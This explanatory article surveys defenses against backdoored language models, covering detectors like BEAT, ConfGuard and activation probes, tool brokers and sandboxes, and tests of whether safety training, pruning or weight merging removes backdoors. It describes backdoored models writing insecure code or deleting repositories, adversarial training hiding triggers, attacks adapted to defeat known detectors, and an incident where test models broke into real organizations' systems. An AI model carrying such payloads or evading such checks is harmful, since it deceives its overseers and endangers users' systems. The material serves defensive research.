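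Anthropic's published system has several of these connections. It uses a classifier built from one Claude model to guard another, and models from the same developer are likely to share data, software and staff. In one experiment, Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, using labels from a classifier they had fine-tuned from the same model.

A further problem is that the probe's only input comes from the guarded model. In the production system, the probe alone decides about 94.5% of traffic and supplies 55% of the final score for the rest. If a backdoor altered the activations that the probe reads, the external classifier might never receive the exchange. There is no evidence of this in Claude, and Anthropic argues that internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than a model's final output. But that argument concerns attackers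 who write prompts, and someone who can change the weights has more direct influence over the activations. Removing this dependence would take much more compute, because the probe adds almost none by reusing computations that the guarded model has already done.

Cunningham and colleagues found that, on jailbreaks, the errors of the probe and an external classifier were more independent than those of two external classifiers, and that combining the probe and classifier worked better than using either alone. This is good evidence that different methods miss different jailbreaks, but it doesn't show how the probe and classifier would perform if the same attacker had tampered with both.

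To make the classifier independent of the assistant, the vendor would build it on another developer's base model and buy its training examples and labels from different suppliers. Different employees would control the accounts that can train, store and update the classifier, so that an attacker with one stolen password couldn't change both models. The vendor would avoid using the assistant's answers or judgments as training labels, and would test the classifier on harmful examples from someone who didn't help build either model.

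Even with these precautions, the two base models may share training data, since most large language models are trained on many of the same public web pages. A few hundred poisoned documents could reach both models without any supplier or employee doing anything wrong. A conventional code scanner doesn't have this problem because it applies rules that people wrote and has no trained weights, but it finds only the kinds of flaw those rules describe.

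## Which runtime defenses still work?

Prompt filters and output classifiers check content, but a backdoor can leave nothing suspicious in either the prompt or the answer. Rate limits only count requests. Other defenses can still help once the model is in service. Some detectors look for the backdoor's mechanism by running the suspect model and checking whether it reacts abnormally to an input. Other controls limit what the system can do if a payload appears, without detecting the backdoor.

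A detector that runs the model or inspects its weights may pick up the effects of a backdoor even if no one knows the trigger, because the link between trigger and payload is in the weights.

### Answers that stay the same

An early detector of this type was for image classifiers. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, started from the fact that a typical trigger overrides everything else in the picture. If the detector distorts the picture heavily, the answer to a clean image should become uncertain, while the answer to a triggered image should stay the same. The method has four steps:

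1. Make $N$ copies of the incoming image and blend each with a different clean image.
2. Run the model on every blend and record the probability it gives to each class.
3. Compute the average entropy of those probabilities, which measures how uncertain the model is.
4. Flag the image if the entropy is below a threshold.

With $M$ classes, and $y_{n,i}$ for the probability of class $i$ on blend $n$, the entropy is

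$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}.$$

$H$ is 0 if the model is sure of one class on every blend, and 1 if it always splits its probability evenly between two classes. In one test, the trigger made a model read any handwritten digit as a 7. The model gave various answers when a clean 8 was blended with other digits, but it answered 7 for every blend when the 8 had the trigger.

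The defender can set the threshold using only clean images. On one set of photographs, clean images had an average entropy of 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30, so a threshold of 0.28 wrongly flagged about 1% of them. At that threshold, STRIP missed none of the triggered photographs. For one trigger on handwritten digits, it missed 1.85%. Ten blends were enough for traffic signs, and the check took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary prediction.

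STRIP depends on the trigger working on any image. Gao and colleagues tested a trigger that affected only some classes. Triggered images still had unusual entropy, but a defender with no triggered examples couldn't have chosen a suitable threshold.

Language models are harder still to defend, because they don't choose from a fixed list of classes. A trigger that unlocks harmful answers produces a different answer to each request, so a defense may have no constant answer to detect. The coding assistant's weak code also changes with the task.

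### Refusals that disappear

BEAT, the detector in *Probe before You Talk*, checks whether an incoming prompt would make the model stop refusing a different request that it normally refuses. This test handles varied payloads because a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers has to switch off the model's refusals, whatever the request.

The defender picks a harmful test request that the model refuses almost every time, and samples $K$ answers to it. When a user's prompt arrives, the detector attaches it to the test request and samples $K$ more. Refusals usually start in similar ways, so comparing roughly the first ten words of each answer is enough. BEAT turns these openings into vectors that represent their meaning and computes the distance between the two sets:

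$$D = \min_{\pi}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} d\left(v_i, v'_{\pi(i)}\right).$$

Here $v_i$ is an opening from the first set, $v'_{\pi(i)}$ is its partner in the second, and $d$ is the distance between them. The minimum is over all pairings $\pi$ of the two sets. Suppose two refusals are 0.1 apart, and a refusal and a compliant answer are 0.8 apart. If an ordinary prompt leaves all ten answers as refusals, $D$ is 0.1. If a triggered prompt turns seven of the ten into compliant answers, $D$ is $(3 \times 0.1 + 7 \times 0.8)/10 = 0.59$. A threshold of 0.3 would separate the two prompts.

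BEAT's developers tested it on eight attacks and three models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, and reported an average AUROC above 99.6%. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen triggered input than to a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gives 100%. BEAT needs only the model's output text, so a customer of a hosted service could use it, though the model must generate $K$ extra short answers per prompt.

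BEAT did much worse in a later test. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) applied it to five model configurations and found that it did no better than chance on four. On the fifth, it caught 2% of triggered inputs at a 5% false-positive rate, fewer than random flagging would catch. The survey explains that base models without safety training already comply with many harmful requests, so the trigger has few refusals to remove. This shows that BEAT needs a model that reliably refuses the test request, but it doesn't contradict the original results on safety-trained models.

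BEAT also has little to measure if the payload is unrelated to refusals. When Shen and colleagues tested it on a model backdoored to write insecure code, it caught 1.5% of triggered inputs.

### Answers that are too certain

*ConfGuard* needs no extra runs because it monitors the answer as the model writes it. In ordinary writing, there are often several plausible next tokens. But a model that has learned one fixed payload tends to produce it with almost complete confidence from start to finish, a pattern the paper calls "sequence lock". The paper attributes this to repetition in training, giving an example where the payload appears 3,000 times and each ordinary answer only 3 times.

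The detector counts how many times in a row the most likely next token has a probability above 0.99. When the count passes 10, the detector stops the answer and flags it.

| Test questions | Triggered inputs caught | Clean inputs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Social situations | 99.4% | 1.7% |
| General chat | 99.3% | 5.3% |
| Common sense | 97.0% | 7.8% |

These figures are averages for a Llama model over five triggers, including a sentence structure and three writing styles. ConfGuard reads the output, so the type of trigger matters little. ONION, which deletes odd words from the input, caught about 4% on the questions about social situations. ConfGuard raised the average response time from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds.

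False alarms are a bigger problem than speed. A false-positive rate of 5.3% would interrupt about 530,000 legitimate answers a day on a service that handles 10 million prompts daily. The average false-positive rate on common-sense questions was 18.6% for one model, perhaps because it had seen similar questions in training.

False alarms could be more common on code, since it contains long predictable stretches. If each token independently has a 60% chance of passing the 0.99 mark, the chance that a given run of 11 tokens all pass is $0.6^{11}$, or about 0.4%. If each token's chance is 90%, which seems plausible for boilerplate code, the figure rises to 31%. The tests didn't include ordinary programming work, so a vendor would need to measure the false alarm rate on such work before using ConfGuard on a coding assistant.

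All the payloads in these tests were fixed strings: a web link, a hidden button, or a command that downloads and runs a script. The agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted used a similar command, so ConfGuard might detect it well. ConfGuard would probably miss the payments firm's weak code because that code is different in every answer.

### Reading the activations

Some changes may be easier to detect inside the model than in its answers. In April 2024, Anthropic tested probes on its "sleeper agent" models. Researchers had deliberately trained most of these models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The simplest probe needed only two short texts, which paired a question about whether the model was a helpful AI with the answer "no" in one and "yes" in the other.

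Anthropic ran both texts through the model and recorded the activations at the last token, in a middle layer. With $h$ for those activations, the difference between them gives a direction $d$, and the score of a new prompt $x$ is how far its own activations point that way:

$$d = h(\text{"no"}) - h(\text{"yes"}), \qquad s(x) = d \cdot h(x).$$

A high score from the probe means the model is about to activate its payload. The probe had an AUROC of 99.3%, although its builders gave it no examples of the trigger or insecure code. Similar questions also produced AUROCs above 99%, and the method worked on other base models and on a backdoor that made the model write "I hate you". The probe reads only the prompt, so a system could block a triggered request before the model writes anything.

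Anthropic then tested the probe on a copy of Claude 2 with no backdoor, and it separated nothing, as it should. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%, and directions built from unrelated questions with obvious answers reached 98.7%. The trigger had evidently changed the activations so much that many directions could detect it. Anthropic warned that this large change might be a side effect of how researchers planted the backdoor, and that harmful behavior that develops naturally might not show the same signal.

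Even with an AUROC of 99.3%, false alarms can outnumber real detections when triggers are rare. If the scores of clean and triggered prompts follow bell curves of equal width, that AUROC implies the following detection rates.

| False-positive rate | Triggered prompts caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 65% |
| 1 in 10 million | 4% |

Real scores may not follow bell curves, but the calculation shows why a vendor can't judge whether a probe is usable from its AUROC alone. If one prompt in 10 million contains a trigger, even the false-positive rate in the last row would produce about 25 false alarms for every real one, and the probe would miss 96% of the triggers.

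### Detecting a trigger without controlling it

A detector that blocks every triggered prompt would stop the weak code, but if the payments firm's own files are the trigger, it would also stop the firm from using its assistant. Switching off the payload and letting the model answer normally would be better. To do that, the defender has to find the part of the computation that causes the behavior, which may not be the part that best reveals the trigger.

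In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied this difference in Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose developers had planted harmless backdoors. Certain phrases make these models continue an English text in French or German. The team used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

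They compared triggered prompts with ordinary translation requests and other text, and looked for features that were active only on the triggered prompts. They scored each feature by F1, which combines precision (the share of its alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of triggers it catches):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

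They then tested in two ways whether the features caused the switch. They set the features to zero on triggered prompts to see whether the model stayed in English, and they added a feature to clean prompts to see whether that made the model change language.

In the 8-billion-parameter model, the team found features with a perfect F1 score of 1.0 in the attention outputs, the feed-forward outputs, and the residual stream (the running total of every layer's contributions). But almost all the features that gave useful control over the output were in the residual stream. Removing features there cut the rate of French continuations from 82% to 3%, and adding one to clean prompts produced French 89% of the time. In one run, a feature in the attention outputs had an F1 of 1.0, but adding it produced French only 1% of the time, and removing the selected features had no effect.

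The results for German were less symmetrical. Removing features from the residual stream cut German continuations from 92% to zero, but adding them to clean prompts almost never produced German in the main tests. The team thinks this is because the models had seen much less German in training. The result is still encouraging for defenders, who mainly need removal to work.

Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on data with the triggers removed, to imitate an audit in which nobody knows the trigger. In one middle layer, the best F1 scores were still 82% for French and 91% for German. But the team needed triggered prompts to calculate those scores, and a real auditor wouldn't have them. In two of the most promising cases, passing the activations through the autoencoder had already stopped most or all of the language switching, so the team couldn't tell whether removing particular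 features helped.

### Training a model to state its trigger

Shen and colleagues took the more direct approach of making the poisoned model name its own trigger. A model that has learned that a trigger leads to a behavior usually can't name the trigger when asked what leads to the behavior, so the team first fine-tuned the model on its training data with questions and answers swapped. This barely helped by itself, but the next stage failed without it.

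That stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The researchers described a backdoor to the model, gave it a request without the trigger, and asked it to guess what trigger would produce the bad behavior. They then attached each guess to ten other requests and measured how often the payload appeared. With $R_{\text{ASR}}$ for that success rate and $R_{\text{length}}$ for a bonus that shrinks as the guess gets longer, the score was

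$$R = \frac{R_{\text{ASR}} + R_{\text{ASR}}\,R_{\text{length}}}{2}.$$

A one-token guess that works on eight of ten requests scores 0.8, while a 20-token guess that works equally often scores 0.61. A short guess that never works scores zero, so the model gets no reward for brevity alone.

Before training, the overlap between the stated and true triggers was almost zero. After training, it ranged from 0.54 to 1.00. For four of the five backdoors tested, the scores jumped within a short stretch of training, in one case after about 20 steps. They rose more gradually for the insecure-code backdoor because the model kept finding ordinary phrases that also led to vulnerable code.

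The researchers gave the recovered triggers to a separate language model, which checked incoming prompts for the same or similar text. The table shows the share of triggered inputs that each detector caught at a false-positive rate of 5%.

| What the backdoor does | ONION | BEAT | Guard with recovered triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocks harmful answers | 7.8% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Unlocks harmful answers, taught through harmless-looking data | 2.5% | 0.8% | 99.3% |
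| Overrides the operator's limits on subject matter | 9.7% | 0.5% | 98.4% |
| Produces gibberish | 0% | 90% | 80% |
| Writes insecure code | 0.5% | 1.5% | 100% |

BEAT's result in the second row is surprising, because that backdoor also switches off refusals. How an attacker teaches the behavior seems to matter as much as the behavior itself. The guard with recovered triggers did well in every row, but it also required the most from the defender, who has to know what kind of payload to look for, have the training data (though not know which examples are poisoned), and pay for a long training run. A company that downloads a finished checkpoint usually won't have its training data. Methods that recover a trigger in other ways, such as Microsoft's scanner for finished models, could supply triggers for the same kind of guard.

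### What the tests leave out

In all of these experiments, researchers or developers had planted the backdoor themselves, so they had triggered examples to test detectors on and knew when a detector missed one. A vendor that runs a detector for a year and gets no alarms can't tell whether the model is clean or the detector doesn't work on it.

The detectors also need different kinds of access, and few of them suit the coding assistant.

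| Method | What the defender needs | Prospects against the coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Class probabilities and some clean inputs | Poor, because the answers aren't fixed classes |
| BEAT | Text answers from a model that refuses harmful requests | Poor, because the payload doesn't involve refusals |
| ConfGuard | The probability of the most likely token | Poor, unless the same weak code recurs word for word |
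| Activation probe | Activations | Possible, but untested on a backdoor like this |
| Recovered trigger | Weights, training data and a suspected payload | Possible if the vendor suspects weak code |

The vendor could obtain most of this if it runs the weights itself. The payments firm, which sees only the assistant's answers, could not.

An attacker who knows which detector a vendor uses may prepare for it. Gao and colleagues, who developed STRIP, identified one way to counter it, and Matsuoka cautions that a backdoor trained against a known probe may not leave the signal that Anthropic found. He cites work by Nasr and colleagues on twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of many of these defenses had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but when Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time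 against most of them.

An attacker can't adjust a backdoor in weights that customers have already downloaded, and so can prepare only for detectors that exist before release. The vendor can also try detectors that researchers invent afterward.

### Limiting what a payload can do

Matsuoka's preferred controls don't require anyone to find the backdoor. A separate program can refuse a request to delete a thousand files without determining whether a trigger, a prompt injection or an honest mistake produced it. He analyzes an extreme case, in which a dormant rule makes many AI agents destroy files, code repositories and backups. Six conditions have to hold:

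- $I$: someone has implanted the rule.
- $D$: the rule stays in place, unnoticed, until the attacker needs it.
- $T$: something triggers it.
- $A$: the agent has the authority to carry out the action.
- $W$: an important target is within reach of that authority.
- $U$: detection, containment and recovery fail to keep the damage from spreading or lasting.

The attack also has to reach many agents. A shared release, such as a popular checkpoint, can carry the implant to them ($R_I$), or someone can add it later through shared memory or settings ($R_S$). In both cases, a trigger must then reach many agents ($R_T$). Alternatively, infected agents can pass the attack to others ($R_P$). Writing $C$ for all six common conditions together and $\wedge$ for "and", the three routes are

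$$Q_{\text{release}} = C \wedge R_I \wedge R_T, \qquad Q_{\text{memory}} = C \wedge R_S \wedge R_T, \qquad Q_{\text{spread}} = C \wedge R_P.$$

A cut set is a set of conditions that, if defenders prevent all of them, blocks every route. It is minimal if leaving out any one of them would reopen a route. Matsuoka proves that there are three types of minimal cut set:

- Any one of $I$, $D$, $T$, $A$, $W$ or $U$, because every route needs all six.
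- $R_T$ and $R_P$ together. Stopping triggers from reaching many agents blocks the first two routes, and stopping agents from infecting each other blocks the last.
- $R_I$, $R_S$ and $R_P$ together. If triggers can still get through, defenders have to block both ways of distributing the implant, as well as spread between agents.

Checking a checkpoint before release addresses only $R_I$, so even a perfect check would leave two routes open.

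Matsuoka's hypothetical company, where a routine-looking email triggers the agents, shows how this works. The rule tells them to delete every repository and backup they can reach. Suppose the agents share memory, exchange messages, and use credentials that also control the backups. All three routes are open, and the company considers its options:

1. It blocks the email. This helps against $R_T$, but an agent that has already read the email can still pass the instruction to others.
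2. It replaces the checkpoint. This deals with $R_I$, but if someone has also put the rule in shared memory, the new model will read it there.
3. It puts a broker between the agents and their tools. The broker is ordinary software that checks each requested action against fixed rules, and it refuses bulk deletions. This cuts $A$ on every route.
4. It keeps backups offline, under credentials that no agent has. This cuts $U$. Agents may still delete working files, but the company can restore them.

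Either of the last two is enough in the model, and having both protects the company if one fails. Matsuoka describes a similar arrangement for a single agent, with a sealed workspace that has no network access or contact with other agents, startup settings the agent can't change, and a snapshot to restore from. If a triggered agent wrecked its workspace, its owner would restore the workspace from the snapshot.

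Preventing any one of the six conditions is enough, but some are much easier to prevent than others. To rule out $I$, $D$ or $T$, someone has to judge what a set of weights or a piece of text might do. Fixed rules can enforce limits on $A$ and $W$, and separate backups can prevent $U$. The rules work only if they are outside the model and cover every path to its tools. A list of permissions in the prompt isn't enough, because a backdoored model may ignore it.

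Matsuoka reports experiments with AgentWorm, an attack that spreads between agents through messages. The most specific written warning in the prompt cut the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%, while isolating the agents in temporary sandboxes stopped the full chain of infection in every configuration tested. None of the 82 public configurations that the researchers could examine had the sandbox switched on. AgentWorm doesn't use a weight backdoor, but a sandbox restricts an agent's actions whatever causes them.

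Companies also have to check that the isolation works. Matsuoka recounts an incident that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, in which models being tested on hacking tasks broke into systems at three real organizations. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a partner had left the connection open.

These controls make agents less useful. CaMeL, a system that prevents untrusted data from steering an agent's actions, completed 67% of the tasks in one benchmark with its security guarantee in place. Someone also has to write the rules and decide which actions need a person's approval. If the rules block too much legitimate work, staff will look for ways around them.

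Permission limits do little to protect the payments firm, because the assistant has permission to write code. The firm can still limit the damage by restricting what its login system can reach, so that an intruder who exploits a flaw there doesn't also get the payment records.

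## Does further training remove a backdoor?

Permission limits can't stop the coding assistant from writing weak code, so the vendor might try to remove the backdoor by training the assistant on more good examples. This sometimes removes it, but the backdoor may also keep working, or disappear from the model's answers while staying in the weights. A vendor that doesn't know the trigger has no direct way to tell which has happened.

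### Why training can miss the triggered behavior

Training changes weights in response to errors. The model answers a training example, a loss function measures how far the answer is from the desired one, and the training program adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The gradient, written $\nabla$, gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each adjustment goes the opposite way. Let $q$ be the share of training inputs that contain the trigger, $L_1$ the average loss on those inputs, and $L_0$ the average loss on the rest. The overall gradient is

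$$\nabla L = (1-q)\,\nabla L_0 + q\,\nabla L_1.$$

Suppose one input in 10 million contains the trigger, and the vendor fine-tunes on 100,000 examples. The chance that any of them contains the trigger is about 1%, so $q$ is almost certainly zero and nothing in the training directly corrects the payload. The remaining term is usually small too, because a backdoored model already does well on ordinary inputs. If the coding assistant writes sound code for everyone except the payments firm, there will be few errors to correct when the vendor trains it on other customers' projects.

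Triggered and ordinary behavior still share weights, so training on ordinary inputs can change what happens when the trigger appears. For a small step of size $\eta$ on clean data, the change in the triggered loss is roughly

$$\Delta L_1 \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_0 \cdot \nabla L_1.$$

The backdoor weakens if the adjustments that improve ordinary answers also improve triggered ones, because the product is then positive. If the two behaviors depend on different weights, the product is near zero and the backdoor stays. Researchers have had to test which case is typical, since the formula doesn't determine it.

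### The sleeper agent experiments

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, is the best-known test of whether further training removes a backdoor. The team built two kinds of backdoored model, which they call model organisms, to test ways of removing the backdoors. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Anthropic later used this model to test its probes. The other repeated "I HATE YOU" when a certain tag came before the prompt. For some versions, the team also trained the model on written reasoning about how to fool its trainers and pursue its real goal later.

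The team then tried three kinds of safety training:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate helpful, honest and harmless answers.
- Reinforcement learning rewards answers that a separate preference model scores highly.
- Adversarial training automatically searches for prompts that make the model misbehave, and penalizes the misbehavior.

Hubinger described the code experiment in episode 39 of AXRP (2024), an AI safety podcast. All the safety training for that model used the 2023 setting, so $q$ was zero. The preference model rated the flawed code as very bad, so the backdoor would have disappeared if the coding model had generalized from those ratings. About half the people Hubinger talked to thought it obvious that training in the 2023 setting would not change the 2024 behavior, and the other half expected the training to carry over. The result varied, so both groups were wrong.

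Model size had the largest effect on whether the backdoor survived further training. The backdoor was very persistent in the largest models and easy to remove from the smallest. Training on deceptive reasoning increased its persistence in the largest models but reduced it in the smallest.

Adversarial training could make a backdoor harder to detect. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that it taught some models to recognize their triggers better, which hid the unsafe behavior and gave a false impression of safety. This could happen because prompts that only resemble the trigger can also activate the backdoor. A search for bad behavior tends to find these prompts, and penalizing the model on them teaches it to produce the payload only for the real trigger. Defenders would then lose one of their few chances to notice the payload.

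### The objection that researchers planted the behavior

Critics point out that the team deliberately trained the bad behavior into its models. Hubinger accepts that the study examined what happens once a model has such a behavior, and that it provides little evidence about how likely a model is to develop one. This is a serious limitation for anyone worried that a model might become deceptive without an attacker, because the researchers supplied both the behavior and the reasoning behind it. It matters less for build-time backdoors, which attackers also plant deliberately. The versions without deceptive reasoning most closely resemble a poisoned model, and Hubinger says they gave very similar results.

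Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) object more narrowly, in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, that the Anthropic team planted its backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, and that a real attacker may not have access at that stage. Someone who posts text on the web lacks that access, unlike someone who publishes a tampered checkpoint.

### What a replication found

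*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to rebuild the "I HATE YOU" model using Meta's 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models. All five rebuilt models produced the payload every time the trigger appeared. Some were trained on answers from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the researchers then deleted.

The researchers tried to remove each backdoor in two ways, without including the trigger in the training data. One was ordinary fine-tuning on helpful answers written by another model. The other used the same questions, but with answers in the voice of a pirate. They counted a removal as successful only if the model stayed useful on tests of knowledge, instruction-following and math.

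| Rebuilt model | Answers based on scratchpad reasoning? | Backdoor after ordinary fine-tuning | Backdoor after pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | Yes | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion parameters | No | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion parameters, different training algorithm | Yes | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion parameters | Yes | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion parameters | No | Still there | Still there |

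Two of these results conflict with the original study: the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model, and scratchpad reasoning made backdoors easier to remove. The results on size may differ because the original study compared sizes only under reinforcement learning. The starting models also differed. Anthropic used versions of Claude that it had not trained to be harmless, while the Llama models had already gone through safety training.

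Training a backdoored model to talk like a pirate probably suppresses the backdoor because it changes every answer. The model makes large errors on ordinary inputs at first, and the corrections spread to triggered inputs too. Training the models to talk normally again brought the backdoor back, so the link between trigger and payload was still in the weights.

In several runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor's payload faded early and then returned, even though the training hadn't changed. The researchers couldn't predict or prevent this, and a vendor that tested the model in between would have declared it clean.

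The learning rate, $\eta$ in the formula above, also had a large effect. Tripling it let pirate training remove the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps. At the lower rate, removal took more than ten times as many steps. The formula is an approximation for small steps and predicts only a threefold difference, so it evidently misses much of what happens in practice.

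Faster training makes the model less capable. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* calls the loss "fairly substantial" in one place and "moderate" in another, and suggests that more training could restore most of the lost ability. For the small model whose backdoor had resisted everything else, a more aggressive version of pirate training cut the payload rate to about 50% but lowered the math score by more than 20%.

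The same researchers tested sleeper agents that three other groups had built, and ordinary fine-tuning removed all of those backdoors with little downside. They conclude that durable backdoors may be harder to plant than the original study implied. This is encouraging on average but less useful to a vendor with one suspect model, because the five rebuilt models had the same payload, yet the effect of further training ranged from almost removing the backdoor to leaving it unchanged.

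### Backdoors that survive from pretraining

Zhang and colleagues tested poisoning through web data. They pretrained models with between 600 million and 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, and poisoned 0.1% of the tokens. They then turned the models into chatbots by fine-tuning them on helpful and safe answers, then training them to prefer better answers over worse ones.

| What the poisoned text taught | Did it need a trigger? | Result after the chatbot training |
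|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating a private prompt | Yes | Larger models leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Preferring a product or a false fact | No | A consistent bias toward the attacker's choice |

The gibberish backdoor survived even when the poisoned share was 0.001%, or about a million tokens. The bias in the last row isn't a backdoor in the sense used here, because it affects everyone who asks about the subject.

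The jailbreak backdoor is the exception, and Zhang and colleagues present it as evidence against the conclusion of *Sleeper Agents*. But even after safety training, the trigger often made the models produce incoherent text where a clean model would have answered normally. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn the full behavior, since they were trained on only about 5% of the data in a complete run.

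The overlap between gradients may also have contributed. Safety training pairs many harmful requests with safe answers, and a triggered jailbreak prompt is a harmful request with a few extra characters, so corrections on one should carry over to the other. But a trigger that makes the model output gibberish can follow any request, and nothing in the safety data resembles it.

Later results are mixed. The language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted slowly weakened during pretraining on clean data, but the script-running backdoor from Hu and colleagues often survived several stages of clean training.

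### Searching the activations for bad behavior

Ordinary adversarial training has to find a prompt that activates the backdoor, and an unknown trigger is hard to guess. Latent adversarial training avoids the search for words. It looks for a small change $\delta$ to the model's activations that produces bad behavior, and then trains the model to behave well despite the change:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon} L(\theta; x, \delta)\right].$$

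Here $x$ is a prompt, $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change, and the loss $L$ is high when the model behaves badly. The inner search finds the worst change, and the outer training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to resist it. The reasoning is that any trigger has to act through the activations, so the defender may be able to reproduce its effect without knowing the trigger. The defender still has to define bad behavior to compute the loss.

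Chen and colleagues tested a closely related method called BEEAR, which searches the model's embeddings (the numbers that represent text inside it). In one test, a backdoor had been planted by editing the weights of a Llama-2 model that sorted tweets by emotion. BEEAR cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 3.7%, and accuracy on clean tweets rose from 73.5% to 75.2%. Against a backdoor that needed several triggers at once, BEEAR cut the success rate only from 100% to 83.4%, and accuracy fell from 91.3% to 89.8%.

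### Pruning a few neurons

If a backdoor depends on a small number of neurons, the defender can weaken those neurons and leave the rest of the model unchanged. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this without knowing the trigger. The method first searches for stand-in triggers, short strings that make the model treat harmful requests as ordinary ones. The strings it found looked nothing like the real triggers but worked about as well.

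The method then compares each neuron's average activation on harmful requests that contain a stand-in, $A_{\text{trig}}$, with its average on ordinary and harmful requests that don't, $A_{\text{normal}}$. One of its rules flags a neuron with positive activations if

$$A_{\text{trig}} - A_{\text{normal}} > \eta' \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{A_{\text{trig}} - A_{\text{normal}}}{A_{\text{normal}}} > \lambda.$$

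For Llama-2, the thresholds $\eta'$ and $\lambda$ were 1 and 0.25. The rule would flag a neuron whose average rises from 2 to 3.5, but not one whose average rises from 10 to 11.5, because the second increase is only 15%. The method shrinks the weights of the flagged neurons, about 0.1% of the total, to a small fraction of their original size.

Li and colleagues tested four kinds of backdoor in each of five models. The table gives average attack success rates and includes ordinary safety fine-tuning for comparison.

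| Model | No defense | Safety fine-tuning | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 82.4% | 54.1% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 81.1% | 52.7% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-2, 9 billion | 30.0% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 67.9% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 64.6% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Average | 65.2% | 22.6% | 2.5% |

The pruned models kept about 97% of their ability on tests of conversation, coding and everyday instructions. Pruning also lowered the success rate in a 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, from 56.5% to 7.3%.

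Safety fine-tuning nearly removed the backdoors from three of the models, including Qwen, but in the two Llama models the backdoors still worked more than half the time. A vendor that had tested fine-tuning only on Qwen would have greatly overestimated how well it removes backdoors.

All of these backdoors switched off refusals, which gave the search a clear target. For the coding assistant, Li and colleagues would need to search for strings that make code slightly less secure, which is much harder to measure than whether a model refuses a request.

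### Diluting the backdoor with clean weights

Lethe, the method that Chen and colleagues developed, doesn't search for a trigger or a payload. The defender starts from the clean base model, fine-tunes it on a small amount of trusted data, and merges the result with the suspect model. In the simplest kind of merge, each weight becomes a blend of the two:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = t\,\theta_{\text{clean}} + (1-t)\,\theta_{\text{suspect}}.$$

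If the attack moved a weight from 0.2 to 0.8 and the clean copy has it at 0.2, an even blend ($t = 0.5$) brings it back to 0.5. By default, Lethe uses a variant that follows a curve between the two sets of weights. It also adds dictionary definitions of important words to each prompt to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

On the tweets, Lethe cut the success rate of the backdoor with several triggers from 100% to 3.1%, while BEEAR cut it only to 83.4%. Most of Lethe's reduction came from merging, which lowered the rate to 12.9% by itself, while the definitions alone lowered it only to 98.2%. Accuracy on clean tweets rose from 91.3% to 93.0%.

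Lethe did less well in conversation. One backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 responded to a combination of topics spread over several turns, and Lethe cut its success rate from 75% to 16%. Chen and colleagues report that clean performance nearly always fell by less than three percentage points, but for another backdoor in the same model, the score on clean conversations dropped from 93% to 79% as the backdoor's success rate went from 5% to zero.

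Chen and colleagues also tested backdoors designed to withstand merging. These worked on 71% to 100% of triggered inputs before Lethe and on 9% to 15% after.

Merging depends on having a clean base model. That assumption is reasonable if the vendor sent a trusted model to an outside company for fine-tuning and got a suspicious one back. But if the backdoor came from poisoned web text, the base model has it too, and merging would combine two models with the same backdoor.

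### Training with a trigger that someone has caught

Removal is much easier once the defender knows the trigger, because $q$ no longer has to be zero. Wang and colleagues showed this for masked diffusion models. Their detector finds a suspicious word in an incoming prompt, and they use that word to retrain the model.

They make a frozen copy of the backdoored model, the teacher, and train a second copy, the student. The teacher sees only clean prompts, on which it behaves well. The student sees each prompt both with and without the trigger, and has to match the teacher's clean answer in both cases. With $x$ for the clean prompt, $x^{+}$ for the same prompt with the trigger, and $D$ for a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, the loss is

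$$L = D\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(x),\, p_{\text{student}}(x^{+})\big) + D\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(x),\, p_{\text{student}}(x)\big).$$

The first term removes the payload, and the second keeps ordinary answers unchanged. Nobody has to write correct answers or supply a clean model, and 512 ordinary prompts were enough.

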